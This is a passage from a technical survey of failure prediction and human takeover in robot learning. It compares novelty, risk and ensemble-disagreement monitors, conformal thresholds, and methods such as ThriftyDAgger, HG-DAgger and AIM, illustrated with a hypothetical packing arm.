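| Novelty | False alarm | Miss | Usually no alarm |
| Disagreement | False alarm if the mug affects the policies' actions | Miss if all the policies learned the same mistake | Usually no alarm |
| Distance to expert | No alarm if the learner still acts like the expert | Alarm only if the fatal difference is large enough | Alarm if the expert would try something else |
| Risk | No alarm if the estimate carries over to new objects | Alarm if the training data include falls | Alarm from one minus success, none from a safety critic |
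| Lack of progress | No alarm | No useful alarm | Alarm |

The stair is the worst case for novelty detection, because every safe trip past it gives the robot more images of stairs and makes the place look more normal. A risk estimate could recognise the danger, but it has to be learned from examples of falls, and a robot that has never fallen gives its own critic none. The monitor then has the same problem as a model-free agent, which has to experience failures before it can learn to avoid them.

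When the arm is at the rim of the box, the two versions of risk give opposite results. The arm will probably never finish, so the risk based on its chance of success is high. But it will not hurt anyone, so a safety critic that counts only injuries stays near zero. An overseer who has agreed to prevent catastrophes and tolerate clumsiness would want the critic. If the overseer also wants the arm to make good use of its training time, the version based on success is more useful, although it combines two kinds of failure in one number, so the overseer cannot tell which to expect.

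### Why exploration sets off the alarm

Exploration often leads an agent to states it has not visited, so it is likely to set off a novelty alarm whether or not there is any danger. Some exploration methods even reward novelty outright. In *random network distillation*, one network $h_0$ has random weights that never change, while a second network $h$ learns to copy its outputs on the states the agent has visited. The copy is usually poor on other states, so the error

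$$u_{\text{rnd}}(s) = \lVert h(s) - h_0(s) \rVert^2$$

is a measure of novelty. Researchers introduced it as a bonus for exploration. The agent receives $r + \lambda\,u_{\text{rnd}}(s)$ instead of $r$, with $\lambda$ setting the size of the bonus, and it learns to look for states where the error is large. Other researchers now use the same error to warn that a robot is about to fail. An agent trained with both would earn a bonus for entering exactly the states that call the overseer.

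Retraining the novelty model does not settle the conflict. Without retraining, the packing arm's new skills get higher and higher novelty scores, so the alarms can become more frequent as the arm improves. If the engineer retrains the model on everything the arm has done, each visit to a state lowers that state's score, whether or not the visit went well. After enough visits in which the arm misses a hand by a centimetre, passing close to a hand counts as normal.

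Disagreement and distance to the expert have a similar problem early in learning, when the ensemble has little data and the agent rarely acts like the expert. Risk depends on the policy rather than on unfamiliarity. A critic trained on the arm's first attempts may overestimate the danger of reaching into the box long after the arm has become good at it. It may also underestimate a danger that appears only once the arm has learned to move fast.

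Even a low rate of false alarms would be hard for the overseer to tolerate. If exploration set off a false alarm on only 1% of the packing arm's harmless decisions, the overseer would face about 360 false alarms an hour, or a hundred for every real danger. A useful predictor therefore needs some way to judge which unfamiliar states are bad.

### A proposal to let a human sort the outliers

In *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Safe Exploration through Anomaly Prediction and Intervention*, Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues (2022) propose that a human supply this judgement before exploration begins. Their position paper on autonomous driving sets out a method but reports no experiments. The method starts from past data or human demonstrations because they assume that training a driving policy from scratch takes too long and involves too much unsafe exploration.

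During the first phase, the agent does not explore. An unsupervised anomaly detector, which needs no labels, searches the stored data for outliers, and a human sorts these into correct and erroneous. The correct outliers go into the policy's training data. An anomaly predictor, built from the erroneous outliers and a model of how the environment changes, estimates whether an action is likely to lead to a similar error. In the second phase, the agent explores and uses the predicted anomaly score to choose its actions.

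Sorting the anomalies separates this approach from a plain novelty alarm. A driver who swerves around a fallen branch and a driver who drifts across the lane marking both produce rare data, and a detector may score them equally. Discarding both would deprive the agent of a valuable example of a correct manoeuvre, while keeping both would teach it to drift. The detector also saves human time. If it passed on the strangest 1% of an hour's data from the packing arm, the human would have 360 decisions to judge instead of 36,000, and could judge them without hurrying while the arm was still.

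Rajendran and colleagues describe three ways of using the predictor. In *safe self-exploration*, the agent takes the least risky action:

$$a_t = \arg\min_a A(s_t, a)$$

Taken literally, this rule would often keep the packing arm still, since a still arm seldom hurts anyone. A workable version would need to weigh the score against the expected reward, for instance by choosing the most valuable action among those with an acceptably low score. In *learning from intervention*, the agent follows its own policy and an oracle, a trusted overseer with its own policy, intervenes. In *joint execution*, the agent and the oracle are both ready to act, and the less risky of the two takes control. Joint execution could prevent the agent from freezing, but the oracle must always have a proposed action available, which a human could hardly manage at ten decisions a second.

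However carefully the human sorts the anomalies, the proposal can miss dangers, because the human judges only what the detector selects. A dangerous reach that looks much like an ordinary one is not an outlier, so it would never get to the human. The human also wouldn't see a danger that has not yet occurred in the data, and exploration is likely to find new ones. The 2017 blocker learned from the actions the agent proposed during training, which covers more of the agent's new behaviour but requires someone to watch while it happens.

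The proposal seems to have remained untested. A year later, the same four authors tested an outlier detector in *Unsupervised Unknown Unknown Detection in Active Learning* (Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, 2023). They used ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, and the test involved no agent or exploration. An online bibliography, *Prajit T. Rajendran*, lists at least 22 papers by the first author from 2021 to 2025. Most are about video streaming, and no title suggests an experiment on the 2022 method.

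### Learning from recorded failures

Other researchers have tested predictors on running agents, and their methods differ most in where the examples of failure come from. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) collected examples by letting a trained agent fail a few hundred times in simulation. Their monitor uses only the action values $Q(s,a)$ that the agent computes at each step, without camera images or any other description of the surroundings, so it works with any Q-learning agent that chooses from a fixed set of actions.

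The monitor first groups states that the agent values alike. It divides each action value by a bucket size $d$ and rounds up, which gives a bucket number for each action:

$$b_a(s) = \lceil Q(s,a)/d \rceil$$

Two states belong to the same group if their bucket numbers match for every action $a$.

With $d = 0.2$, for example, values of 0.43 and 0.57 fall into the same bucket and 0.61 falls into the next. In a driving task, this reduced 115,730 distinct states to 136 groups. The monitor keeps a list with one entry per group, which is 1 if the agent has visited that group so far in the episode and 0 if it hasn't. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that each make their own prediction, uses this list to estimate the probability that the episode will end in a safety violation.

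The alarm uses the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around the average $\bar X(t)$ of the trees' predictions:

$$\bar X(t) + 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}} \ge 0.5$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the predictions and $m$ is the number of trees. This makes the alarm go off earlier than the average alone would, at the price of more false alarms. The interval shows how closely the forest has settled on its average, which is a narrower matter than how likely the forest is to be right. An engineer could halve its width by using four times as many trees, without collecting a single new example.

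Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 new episodes of each of three simulated tasks. In Cart-Pole, a cart balances a pole, and moving too far from the centre of the track is a violation. In Mountain-Car, a weak car rocks back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb a hill, and must not cross the left border. In the highway task, a car must not collide with other cars on a three-lane road.

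| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes in the training data | 215 of 2,200 | 279 of 2,200 | 222 of 4,000 |
| Violations predicted | 99 of 99 | 132 of 132 | 40 of 59 |
| Safe episodes with a false alarm | 11 of 901 | 2 of 868 | 46 of 941 |
| Average steps left after the alarm | 104.5 | 74.2 | 3.1 |
| Fewest steps left after the alarm | 67 | 57 | 1 |

The excellent results on the two simple tasks may depend heavily on the tasks themselves. The monitored agent always chooses the same action in the same state, and the physics of Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car contains no randomness. The starting position therefore determines the whole episode, and the monitor only has to recognise early which kind of episode it is.

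The highway task, where other cars move and the agent can observe only those nearby, is more like the packing bench. In this task, the monitor missed about a third of the collisions, and about half of its alarms were false. Zolfagharian and colleagues report a recall of 96.6% after step 10, but this averages the recall for safe and unsafe episodes, weighted by how common each is. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 94.1% on the same measure. They also describe the warnings as coming about halfway through an episode, which is true of all three tasks, but in a short episode that leaves only about three decisions.

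A richer input for the highway task, a count of how often the agent had visited each group of states, improved the predictions late in the episode but raised false alarms from 46 to 67. The extra accuracy comes from waiting for more evidence, which reduces the lead time.

A more basic obstacle to using the method for safe exploration is that it assumes a policy that makes no random choices, on the grounds that safety-critical systems should avoid random actions. Exploration consists largely of such actions. The action values also change while an agent learns, so a group of states that once preceded collisions may no longer predict them. The forest would repeatedly need new examples of failure, and each failure on the packing bench would be an injury.

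### Learning from past interventions

A human who steps in before a failure leaves a record of where the failure seemed likely. Liu and colleagues used these records to train a monitor without letting the robot fail. The monitor signals when a human should watch, and the human decides whether to intervene. Liu and colleagues built the monitor on Sirius, their earlier system, in which a robot arm works under human supervision and learns by imitation from the corrections rather than from a reward.

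Liu and colleagues label the states just before each human intervention as failures, since the human presumably took over because something looked wrong. They train a classifier to distinguish these states from normal operation and from the intervention itself. Giving the intervention its own category improved accuracy, because people often intervene in states that closely resemble the failures.

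The inputs are camera images and the positions of the arm's joints, which an encoder compresses into a latent description. A learned model predicts how this description will change after each action. At every step, the monitor works through the following procedure:

1. It imagines 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, by alternating between the arm's policy and the learned model.
2. It measures how far the imagined states lie from the nearest states in the human demonstrations. If the average distance is above a threshold, it asks for a human.
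3. Otherwise it applies the failure classifier $C$ to each imagined future $\hat z^{(i)}$ and averages the results:

$$\hat p_t = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200} C\bigl(\hat z^{(i)}\bigr)$$

4. It asks for a human if this average has exceeded 0.6 at five of the last ten steps.

Requiring five such steps reduces false alarms but delays the alarm. If the classifier recognises a dangerous state as soon as it comes within the ten-step horizon, the fifth positive result arrives when the state is six steps away, which would be 0.6 seconds for the packing arm. The labels mark states from which a human could still rescue the task, which adds some margin.

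Liu and colleagues tested the system on two simulated and two real tasks over three rounds, retraining it after each. A human watched continuously during the first round to provide the interventions. In the third round, the robot and human together completed all the nut assemblies and 98.7% of the threading attempts in simulation. On the real arm, they completed 92.5% of the attempts to pack coffee pods and 82.9% of the gear assemblies, so about one gear assembly in six still failed with the monitor running. ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method that combines disagreement with learned risk, completed only 57.5% to 88.1% of attempts at the same tasks with a similar number of interventions.

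Success rates mix the quality of the warnings with the skill of the arm and the human, so Liu and colleagues also tested the warnings alone. A human watched whole runs and intervened freely, and the researchers then compared the time steps flagged by the monitor with those the human had marked. They did not report recall, false-alarm rate or lead time. Their main measure was the overlap between the two sets of steps:

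$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{steps flagged by both}}{\text{steps flagged by either}}$$

On all four tasks, the monitor scored higher than every method it was compared with, but its scores were low, between 0.21 and 0.32. If the monitor and the human had flagged equally many steps, an overlap of 0.32 would mean that they agreed on 48% of them, and 0.21 would mean 34%. In nut assembly, the average distance between a warning and the nearest intervention was 89 steps, almost nine times the monitor's prediction horizon, so many warnings or interventions must have had no counterpart nearby.

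Part of this mismatch may come from useful early warnings, since a warning well before the human would have reacted counts as a disagreement. The measure rewards matching the human's timing rather than giving enough notice. Each task also had only one human, and another might have intervened at different points.

In Xu and colleagues' puck tasks, the model learned about danger from actual contact with the obstacle. Taking labels from human interventions removes that difficulty but creates another after the first round, because the human then watches only when the monitor raises a warning. If the monitor misses a danger, the human doesn't intervene and no failure label is produced. The monitor can therefore keep missing that danger after retraining, unless it leads to a failure that somebody notices and adds to the data.

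Monitoring was also easier than it would be with an exploring agent, because the arm did not try actions at random and its policy changed only between rounds. Liu and colleagues chose slow tasks in which a human can usually repair a mistake by remote control, and they name faster environments as future work. The monitor's novelty check would be a particular nuisance during exploration, because it triggers a request for help whenever the arm is about to leave the region that the demonstrations cover.

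### Learning from success alone

Many recent robot policies are *generative*. They generate a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, rather than a single next action, and can produce different chunks for the same image. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes the usual procedure. At time $t$, the policy generates actions for the next $H$ steps, the robot carries out the first $H'$, and then the policy generates a new chunk. These policies learn from demonstrations and can go wrong when small errors accumulate or the surroundings change.

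*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor that needs no examples of failure. It computes a novelty score by applying random network distillation to the policy's internal representation of the camera image. It also computes an entropy score for the action chunk, which is higher when the policy is less certain what to do. FIPER uses a small set of successful runs to set a threshold for each score, and it raises an alarm only if both scores, computed over a short time window, exceed their thresholds. The researchers tested it in five simulated and real environments with different kinds of failure.

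The rule that both scores must be high is a direct answer to the problem of the harmless mug. The mug makes the image unfamiliar, but if the policy still has a clear idea of what to do, no alarm follows. In the same way, a choice between two good ways around an obstacle makes the actions uncertain without making the image new. The price is a higher chance of missing something. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two signals catches 80% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases, and that their errors are independent. Combining them in different ways gives these rates:

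| Rule | Dangers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either signal is high | 96% | 9.75% |
| Alarm only if both are high | 64% | 0.25% |

The monitor that Liu and colleagues built on Sirius follows the first rule and calls the human if it detects either unfamiliarity or predicted failure. FIPER follows the second and requires both of its signals. This suits a robot whose failures are only inconvenient and whose operators are busy, but the overseer of the packing arm would have more reason to prefer the first rule. Requiring both signals is especially risky when a policy is confident and wrong. If the arm mistakes a hand for a part and moves towards it without hesitation, its entropy score is low, and FIPER would not raise an alarm however unusual the image was.

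FIPER sets its thresholds from successful runs using conformal prediction, a statistical method that can limit how often a successful run raises a false alarm, provided that new runs resemble those in the calibration set. The method does not limit how often failures are missed, because the calibration set contains no failures. The limit on false alarms may also not hold during exploration, because an agent that is still learning produces runs unlike its earlier ones.

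*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* takes a different pair of signals, namely whether the policy's planned actions are consistent over time and whether the task is making progress. Consistency is a natural thing to check in a generative policy because successive plans overlap. If the robot carries out the first $H'$ actions of a chunk and then plans again, the old and the new plan both cover the remaining $H - H'$ steps. A monitor can compare the range of actions that the policy considered for those steps before and after:

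$$u_{\text{con}}(t) = D\Bigl(\pi\bigl(a_{t+H'\,:\,t+H-1} \mid s_t\bigr),\ \pi\bigl(a_{t+H'\,:\,t+H-1} \mid s_{t+H'}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where $D$ is a distance between two probability distributions. A large value means that the policy keeps changing its mind, as when an arm wavers between two parts and grasps neither. Comparing the whole range of possible actions, and not one sampled plan with another, avoids an alarm when the policy merely picks a different one of two good routes. The stuck arm at the rim of the box can be perfectly consistent, pushing in the same direction every time, and there the progress signal has to raise the alarm.

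Researchers have also begun to study failure detection in *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One such model can perform many tasks, so collecting failures and training a separate monitor for each task is impractical. *SAFE* (2025) addresses failure detection across tasks, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) looks for failure signals in the robot's recorded movements.

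Detecting a failure is a weaker aim than predicting one, though the two are easy to confuse in this literature. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* defines a detector as a function that takes the robot's observations and actions so far and returns 1 if it classifies the run as a failure. In the paper's example, the detector may flag a failure after the robot has missed the object it was supposed to pick up. A warning then is useful if the robot can try again, but the person beside the packing arm would need it earlier. A monitor that runs only when the policy makes a new plan adds further delay. If the arm carried out eight actions between plans, up to 0.8 seconds could pass before the monitor processed a new image.

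## When to call the human and when to hand control back

The packing arm makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% gives its overseer about 360 false alarms an hour. Only 3.6 of the 36,000 decisions are dangerous, so even if the anomaly predictor caught 99% of them, about 1 alarm in 100 would be real.

The trouble comes from the rarity of the danger. Let $p$ be the share of decisions that are dangerous, $r$ the recall (the share of dangerous decisions that raise an alarm) and $f$ the false-alarm rate on harmless decisions. The share of alarms that are real is then

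$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

With $p = 0.0001$ and $f = 0.01$, even perfect recall would leave this share at about 1%. Only a lower false-alarm rate makes much difference. To limit false alarms to six an hour, the predictor could raise one on at most 1 in 6,000 harmless decisions, or about 0.017%. If recall stayed at 99%, about 37% of alarms would then be real.

An engineer can lower the false-alarm rate by raising the threshold, but this also lowers the recall. If the scores of harmless and dangerous decisions followed two bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold to allow only six false alarms an hour would cut this predictor's recall from 99% to about 86%. It would then miss a dangerous decision about every two hours instead of every 28. To reduce false alarms without these extra misses, the engineer needs a signal that better separates harmless decisions from dangerous ones.

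Counting alarms by decision exaggerates the number of interruptions. A slow reach past an unfamiliar mug might raise an alarm at 20 decisions in a row, which the overseer would experience as one interruption. If all the false alarms came in runs of 20, the 360 alarms an hour would amount to 18 interruptions, or one every 200 seconds. That is still often enough that the overseer may stop taking them seriously.

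### Ways to set the threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed value chosen in advance. *HG-DAgger* bases this value on the human's takeovers. Each time the human driver took over from the learner, the system recorded how much the policies in the learner's ensemble disagreed with each other. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of these records, because by then the learner's policy was closer to its final form.

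The researchers checked this threshold by starting the trained policy in simulated states on either side of it. The car had 0.6 collisions and left the road 0.6 times per kilometre when it started below the threshold, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 when it started above. The threshold separated safer states from riskier ones, but it would be a poor trigger for calling the driver because, if the recorded values were spread evenly around their average, half of those takeovers happened below it, where the system would have raised no alarm.

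A fixed threshold also loses its meaning when retraining changes the scale of the scores. A *quantile* avoids this problem because it depends only on how the scores rank. The engineer chooses a budget $\alpha$, the share of steps at which the system may call the human, and sets the threshold so that only a share $\alpha$ of past scores lies above it. For the packing arm, a budget of six calls an hour would mean $\alpha = 1/6{,}000$. This controls the overseer's workload but doesn't ensure that six calls are enough. The threshold would rise or fall with the scores, so the system would call the human at about the same rate whether the arm became more dangerous or safer.

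Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASkDAgger*, let the engineer choose how well the alarms should work. The target can be a *sensitivity*, which is another name for recall, or a *specificity*, which is the share of good actions that go ahead without a call. It can also be a minimum success rate for the robot and human together. When the robot is uncertain, it shows the human what it plans to do, for example by marking on a camera image where it will pick up an object and where it will put it down. The human approves or rejects the plan, and each answer shows whether the robot was right at that level of uncertainty. The system then adjusts the threshold as follows:

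1. It collects recent answers, going back far enough to include a minimum number of useful ones. For a sensitivity target, these are the rejected plans.
2. It corrects the older uncertainty scores for any upward or downward trend since then, because the policy has changed.
3. It fits a curve that gives the probability of a bad plan at each level of uncertainty.
4. For steps at which the robot acted without asking, it draws an artificial outcome from this curve.
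5. It finds the threshold that meets the target on the real and artificial outcomes together. It repeats the draw several times and uses the median threshold.

The robot also asks at random with probability $q$, since otherwise the human would never judge a plan about which the robot was confident. These random questions catch some bad plans that the threshold misses. If the threshold alone has sensitivity $\sigma_\gamma$, the expected total is

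$$\sigma = \sigma_\gamma + q\,(1 - \sigma_\gamma)$$

In their simulated pick-and-place tasks, Luijkx and colleagues set a target of catching 90% of bad plans. The system asked the human at random 20% of the time, so the threshold had to catch only 87.5% of the bad plans. The system kept to the target on every task. In a larger test on handwritten digits, it also kept to nine sensitivity targets and nine specificity targets.

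The packing arm would be a much harder case because its dangerous decisions are rare. If the system asked about a random 20% of the arm's decisions, it would ask 7,200 questions an hour. At 1%, it would still ask 360 an hour but would ask about a dangerous decision only once in 28 hours, so it would learn very little about the dangers it was missing. Luijkx and colleagues intend the method for higher-level choices, such as where to grasp an object, which a robot makes much less often than it adjusts its joints.

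### What conformal prediction guarantees

Under a condition, *conformal prediction* guarantees a limit on the chance that the alarm misses the next danger, which neither a budget nor a tracked target does. FIPER, the failure monitor described earlier, uses it to limit false alarms, but an engineer can use the same method to limit misses. The engineer collects $n$ dangerous examples that were not used to train the predictor and computes their anomaly scores. To limit misses to a share $\alpha$, the engineer sets the threshold $\tau$ at the $k$-th lowest score, where $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$. The system raises an alarm for any score of $\tau$ or more.

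The condition is that the next danger is *exchangeable* with the collected ones, which means that the order in which the $n+1$ examples occurred carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so

$$\Pr\left[\,\text{score of the next danger} < \tau\,\right] \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The guarantee holds however bad the predictor is, because a useless predictor gets a threshold so low that it raises an alarm at almost everything. The guarantee covers only misses, so there can be as many false alarms as before.

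For a miss rate of at most 1%, $k$ must be at least 1, which requires 99 dangerous examples. The packing arm would need about 27.5 hours to produce them, and the overseer would have to recognise and stop every one. The limit also applies only to the average over all dangers. If one danger in a hundred involves the overseer's fingers and the rest involve an elbow, a predictor could miss every danger to the fingers and still meet the 1% limit.

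The condition no longer holds once the arm's policy changes. After an update, the arm may move faster or reach into new places, and its new dangerous decisions may get lower scores than the old ones, so a ranking of the old examples gives no guarantee about the new decisions. The engineer could freeze the policy and collect another 99 examples, but the next update would make those out of date too. Even with a frozen policy, takeovers affect which states the arm reaches next, so data collected under one threshold may not represent what happens under another. *ASkDAgger* corrects for gradual changes in the scores, but its correction is an estimate without a guarantee.

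### Letting the human decide

In *human-gated* takeover, the human watches and takes control whenever it seems necessary, so nobody has to set a threshold. *HG-DAgger* adopts this approach because in some versions of DAgger, control passes at random between the human and the learner at every step. A driver who turns the wheel may find that the car responds late or not at all, and may then overcorrect. The learner then imitates these distorted reactions.

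In *HG-DAgger*, the human who takes over has uninterrupted control until handing it back. In a test on a real car, the driver took over by turning the steering wheel and gave control back by pressing a button. The car had to weave between parked cars that existed only in simulation, while a second person watched for real hazards. All the learners started from 10,000 recorded examples and then collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In 5,000 recorded steps of the final test, the human-gated learner had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger learner had one collision and left the road once, and a learner trained only on recorded driving had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers warn that the test was too short to be statistically convincing.

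They also say that the method is unsuitable where a human cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it, so it cannot be the only safeguard for many of the packing arm's decisions. But a person can use information that the learner's sensors do not provide, such as a colleague saying that she is about to reach into the box. A *robot-gated* system, which decides when to call the human, frees the human for other work but cannot use such information.

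### ThriftyDAgger

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, developed a robot-gated method with separate rules for calling the human and for taking control back. It combines two of the signals introduced earlier: the disagreement within an ensemble of policies, which it treats as a novelty score $N(s)$, and the risk $\rho(s)$ that the robot will not complete the task. The robot calls the human if

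$$N(s_t) > \delta_h \quad \text{or} \quad \rho(s_t) > \beta_h$$

The risk score covers familiar but difficult moments, such as fitting a ring over a peg with little room for error. In unfamiliar surroundings, the risk estimate is unreliable, so novelty alone triggers a call to the human.

During the takeover, the system knows what the human is doing and can compare this directly with what the robot would have done. It returns control only if

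$$\lVert \pi_r(s_t) - \pi_h(s_t) \rVert^2 < \delta_r \quad \text{and} \quad \rho(s_t) < \beta_r$$

where $\pi_r$ is the robot's policy and $\pi_h$ is the human's. The engineer sets only the budget $\alpha_h$. The calling thresholds $\delta_h$ and $\beta_h$ are the values that a share $\alpha_h$ of the robot's past scores exceeded. The return threshold for risk, $\beta_r$, is the median of its past risk scores, and $\delta_r$ is the average difference between human and robot actions in states the human visited. Since $\beta_r$ is much lower than $\beta_h$, a small drop in risk does not end the takeover. A single threshold for both directions could pass control back and forth every time the score wavered around it.

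The return rule can still hand control back too early. Suppose a colleague's hand is in the box, and the overseer holds the packing arm still until the colleague removes it. If the arm's policy also proposes a brief pause, the two actions match, and if the risk estimate is low too, the arm gets control back while the hand is still in the box. This can happen because the rule compares only one action, while the human may be waiting for something several steps ahead.

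A reinforcement learning agent that found a better grip than the overseer's would keep failing the test of similarity to the overseer's actions and might never get control back. ThriftyDAgger learns by imitation, and Hoque and colleagues list interactive reinforcement learning as future work.

### Fewer calls, longer takeovers

In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Each method started with 30 human demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 steps. ThriftyDAgger had a budget of 1%. The methods compared with it included HG-DAgger, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger with a stricter rule for returning control. The first two columns of numbers are averages over successful training episodes, and the third is the second divided by the first.

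| Method | Takeovers per episode | Human-controlled steps per episode | Steps per takeover | Successes without help, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 5 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 9 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 14 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 50 | 73 |

Removing either the novelty score or the risk score from ThriftyDAgger lowered its success rate to 49%. With a human available after training, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger each completed all 20 attempts.

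In the successful episodes, the human controlled the arm for about 42% of the steps, despite the 1% budget. The budget limits how often the robot calls, but the length of each takeover depends on the return rule, under which the human keeps control until the risk falls below its median. Each score also has its own threshold, so the total call rate can exceed 1%. Novelty triggered calls at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%, for a total of nearly 2%.

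Whether this was less work than the alternatives depends on the cost of an interruption. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the human as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers, $I$ is the average number of steps in each, and $L$ is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, also measured in steps. By this measure, the numbers in the table make ThriftyDAgger less work than SafeDAgger if switching costs more than about 8 steps, and less work than LazyDAgger if it costs more than about 52. At the packing arm's ten steps a second, that would be 0.8 and 5.2 seconds. A human who has to look up from another job, understand the situation and reach for the controls could easily need several seconds, so the advantage over SafeDAgger is much safer than the advantage over LazyDAgger.

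The higher success rate also does not show that the robot chose better moments to switch control than the human did. ThriftyDAgger collected more than twice as many human-controlled steps per episode as HG-DAgger, so it may have learned more simply because it had more to imitate. The amount of data cannot fully explain the result, however, since a learner with a similar amount of additional data but no takeovers succeeded only 24 times in 100.

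ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger used more similar amounts of human control in a test on a real surgical robot. The robot had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, guided by camera images. ThriftyDAgger averaged 15.2 human-controlled steps per episode and HG-DAgger 13.9. After training, the robot succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts with ThriftyDAgger and 10 of 15 with HG-DAgger, a difference that could easily be chance. The result suggests that a robot-gated system can learn about as well as a human-gated one without somebody watching all the time.

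### Ten people with three robots each

Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated arms at once, all doing the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, the participants played a card-matching memory game until an arm signaled for help. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three arms instead. Each session lasted 350 steps.

| Method | Takeovers | Human-controlled steps | Rings placed | Card pairs found | Average idle time of the robots, in steps |
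|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | no card game | not measured |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the arms placed 80% more rings than with the next best method, and the participants found 58% more pairs of cards. Participants reported less frustration and mental effort with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. Hoque and colleagues suspect that SafeDAgger interrupted people too often, and that watching three arms at once was too hard.

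This is the most direct evidence that good timing helps the human as well as the robot, though only ten people took part and they still spent about half of each session controlling an arm. An arm that called for help waited in a queue until its supervisor was free, and waiting only delayed the work. The packing arm cannot safely wait in the middle of a fast swing, so it would need a way to stop by itself if it were supervised like this. And since putting a ring on the wrong side of a cylinder is harmless, the study doesn't show how many dangerous moments would have passed without a call.

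### Learning from the human when to ask

ThriftyDAgger's novelty score rests on the assumption that policies disagree where the robot needs help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows how this can fail in a driving simulator. In one case, the car in front suddenly turned right. The supervisor judged that the inexperienced agent needed help, but the policies' actions varied too little to trigger a call. In another, a more experienced agent could already handle a curve, but the policies' disagreement still triggered a call. These two chosen examples do not measure how often either error occurs, but they show that one fixed threshold can produce misses and false alarms at different stages of the same training.

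Their method, AIM, learns a value $Q_I(s,a)$ for how much an action calls for intervention. In each state where the expert has taken control, the expert's own action gets a target of −1. The agent's action gets a target of +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a tolerance. As the agent learns to act like the expert, fewer of its actions get the high target. A second training rule spreads the values back to earlier states:

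$$Q_I(s,a) \approx \gamma \max_{b} Q_I(s',b)$$

This resembles Q-learning, except that a high value means an action needs correcting. The update uses whichever next action most needs correcting, so the warning can spread back to earlier steps and come before the mistake, unlike the penalty for the fatal step in the corridor example. When Cai and colleagues removed this rule, the trained agent's success rate in the driving task fell from 82% to 57%.

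For the first two episodes of AIM, the expert decides when to step in. After that, the agent asks for help when $Q_I$ exceeds a threshold set at the top 5% of its values in past states. With 2,000 steps of the expert's attention, AIM reached an 82% success rate on new roads, close to the expert's 84%. HG-DAgger reached 61% and ThriftyDAgger 58%. In a grid world with four rooms, AIM reached 63% and ThriftyDAgger 42%, even though AIM used only about 400 of the 2,000 expert steps.

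The comparison with HG-DAgger depends on counting a step of watching the same as a step of control, so HG-DAgger's training ended after 2,000 steps, while AIM's continued for 7,700. This way of counting is reasonable if the aim is to free the human for other work. In the driving task, however, AIM used more expert control overall than ThriftyDAgger (24% of steps compared with 21%). Its advantage was in what it learned from those steps.

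Cai and colleagues expect the agent to ask for help less often as its values fall. But a threshold set at the top 5% of stored values falls with them, so about 5% of the stored states always lie above it. The number of calls can decrease only if the agent now visits states with lower values than the stored ones. Shorter takeovers can reduce the expert's work further.

The expert in these experiments was a trained neural network, not a human, and during the first two episodes it stepped in whenever its action differed enough from the agent's. AIM's training targets follow the same rule, so the experiments paired AIM with an expert whose behaviour it was built to predict. A human might ignore a large difference on an empty road and react to a tiny one near a pedestrian.

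### Asking when help will help

A call is also wasted if the human cannot help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) trains a rule for calling that takes this into account. The robot explores an unknown area, and the human can direct it by placing a point on a map. A neural network uses the robot's recent movements and a map of nearby obstacles to predict how much ground the robot would cover by itself, how useful an intervention would be, and the values of asking and not asking. It was trained on 134 missions recorded in simulation, without experimenting on people. The reward favours progress and calls that lead to it, and penalises calls the robot did not need.

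Twenty people, most of them inexperienced, then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors while also checking photographs of objects it had detected. Each person completed three ten-minute missions: one without alerts, one with the learned rule, and one with a fixed rule that raised an alert when the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or covered no new ground for 10.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
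|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored, in m² | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per mission | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by intervention and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Time to recover after an alert, in seconds | not measured | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The difference in recovery time was not statistically significant, and people did not trust the robot more or rate its alerts as more useful with the learned rule. The other differences between the two rules were significant. A separate simulation replayed 40 situations with and without human help, and the robot explored 7.7 m² more with help. This comparison matters because a robot that gets moving again after an alert might have done so without help.

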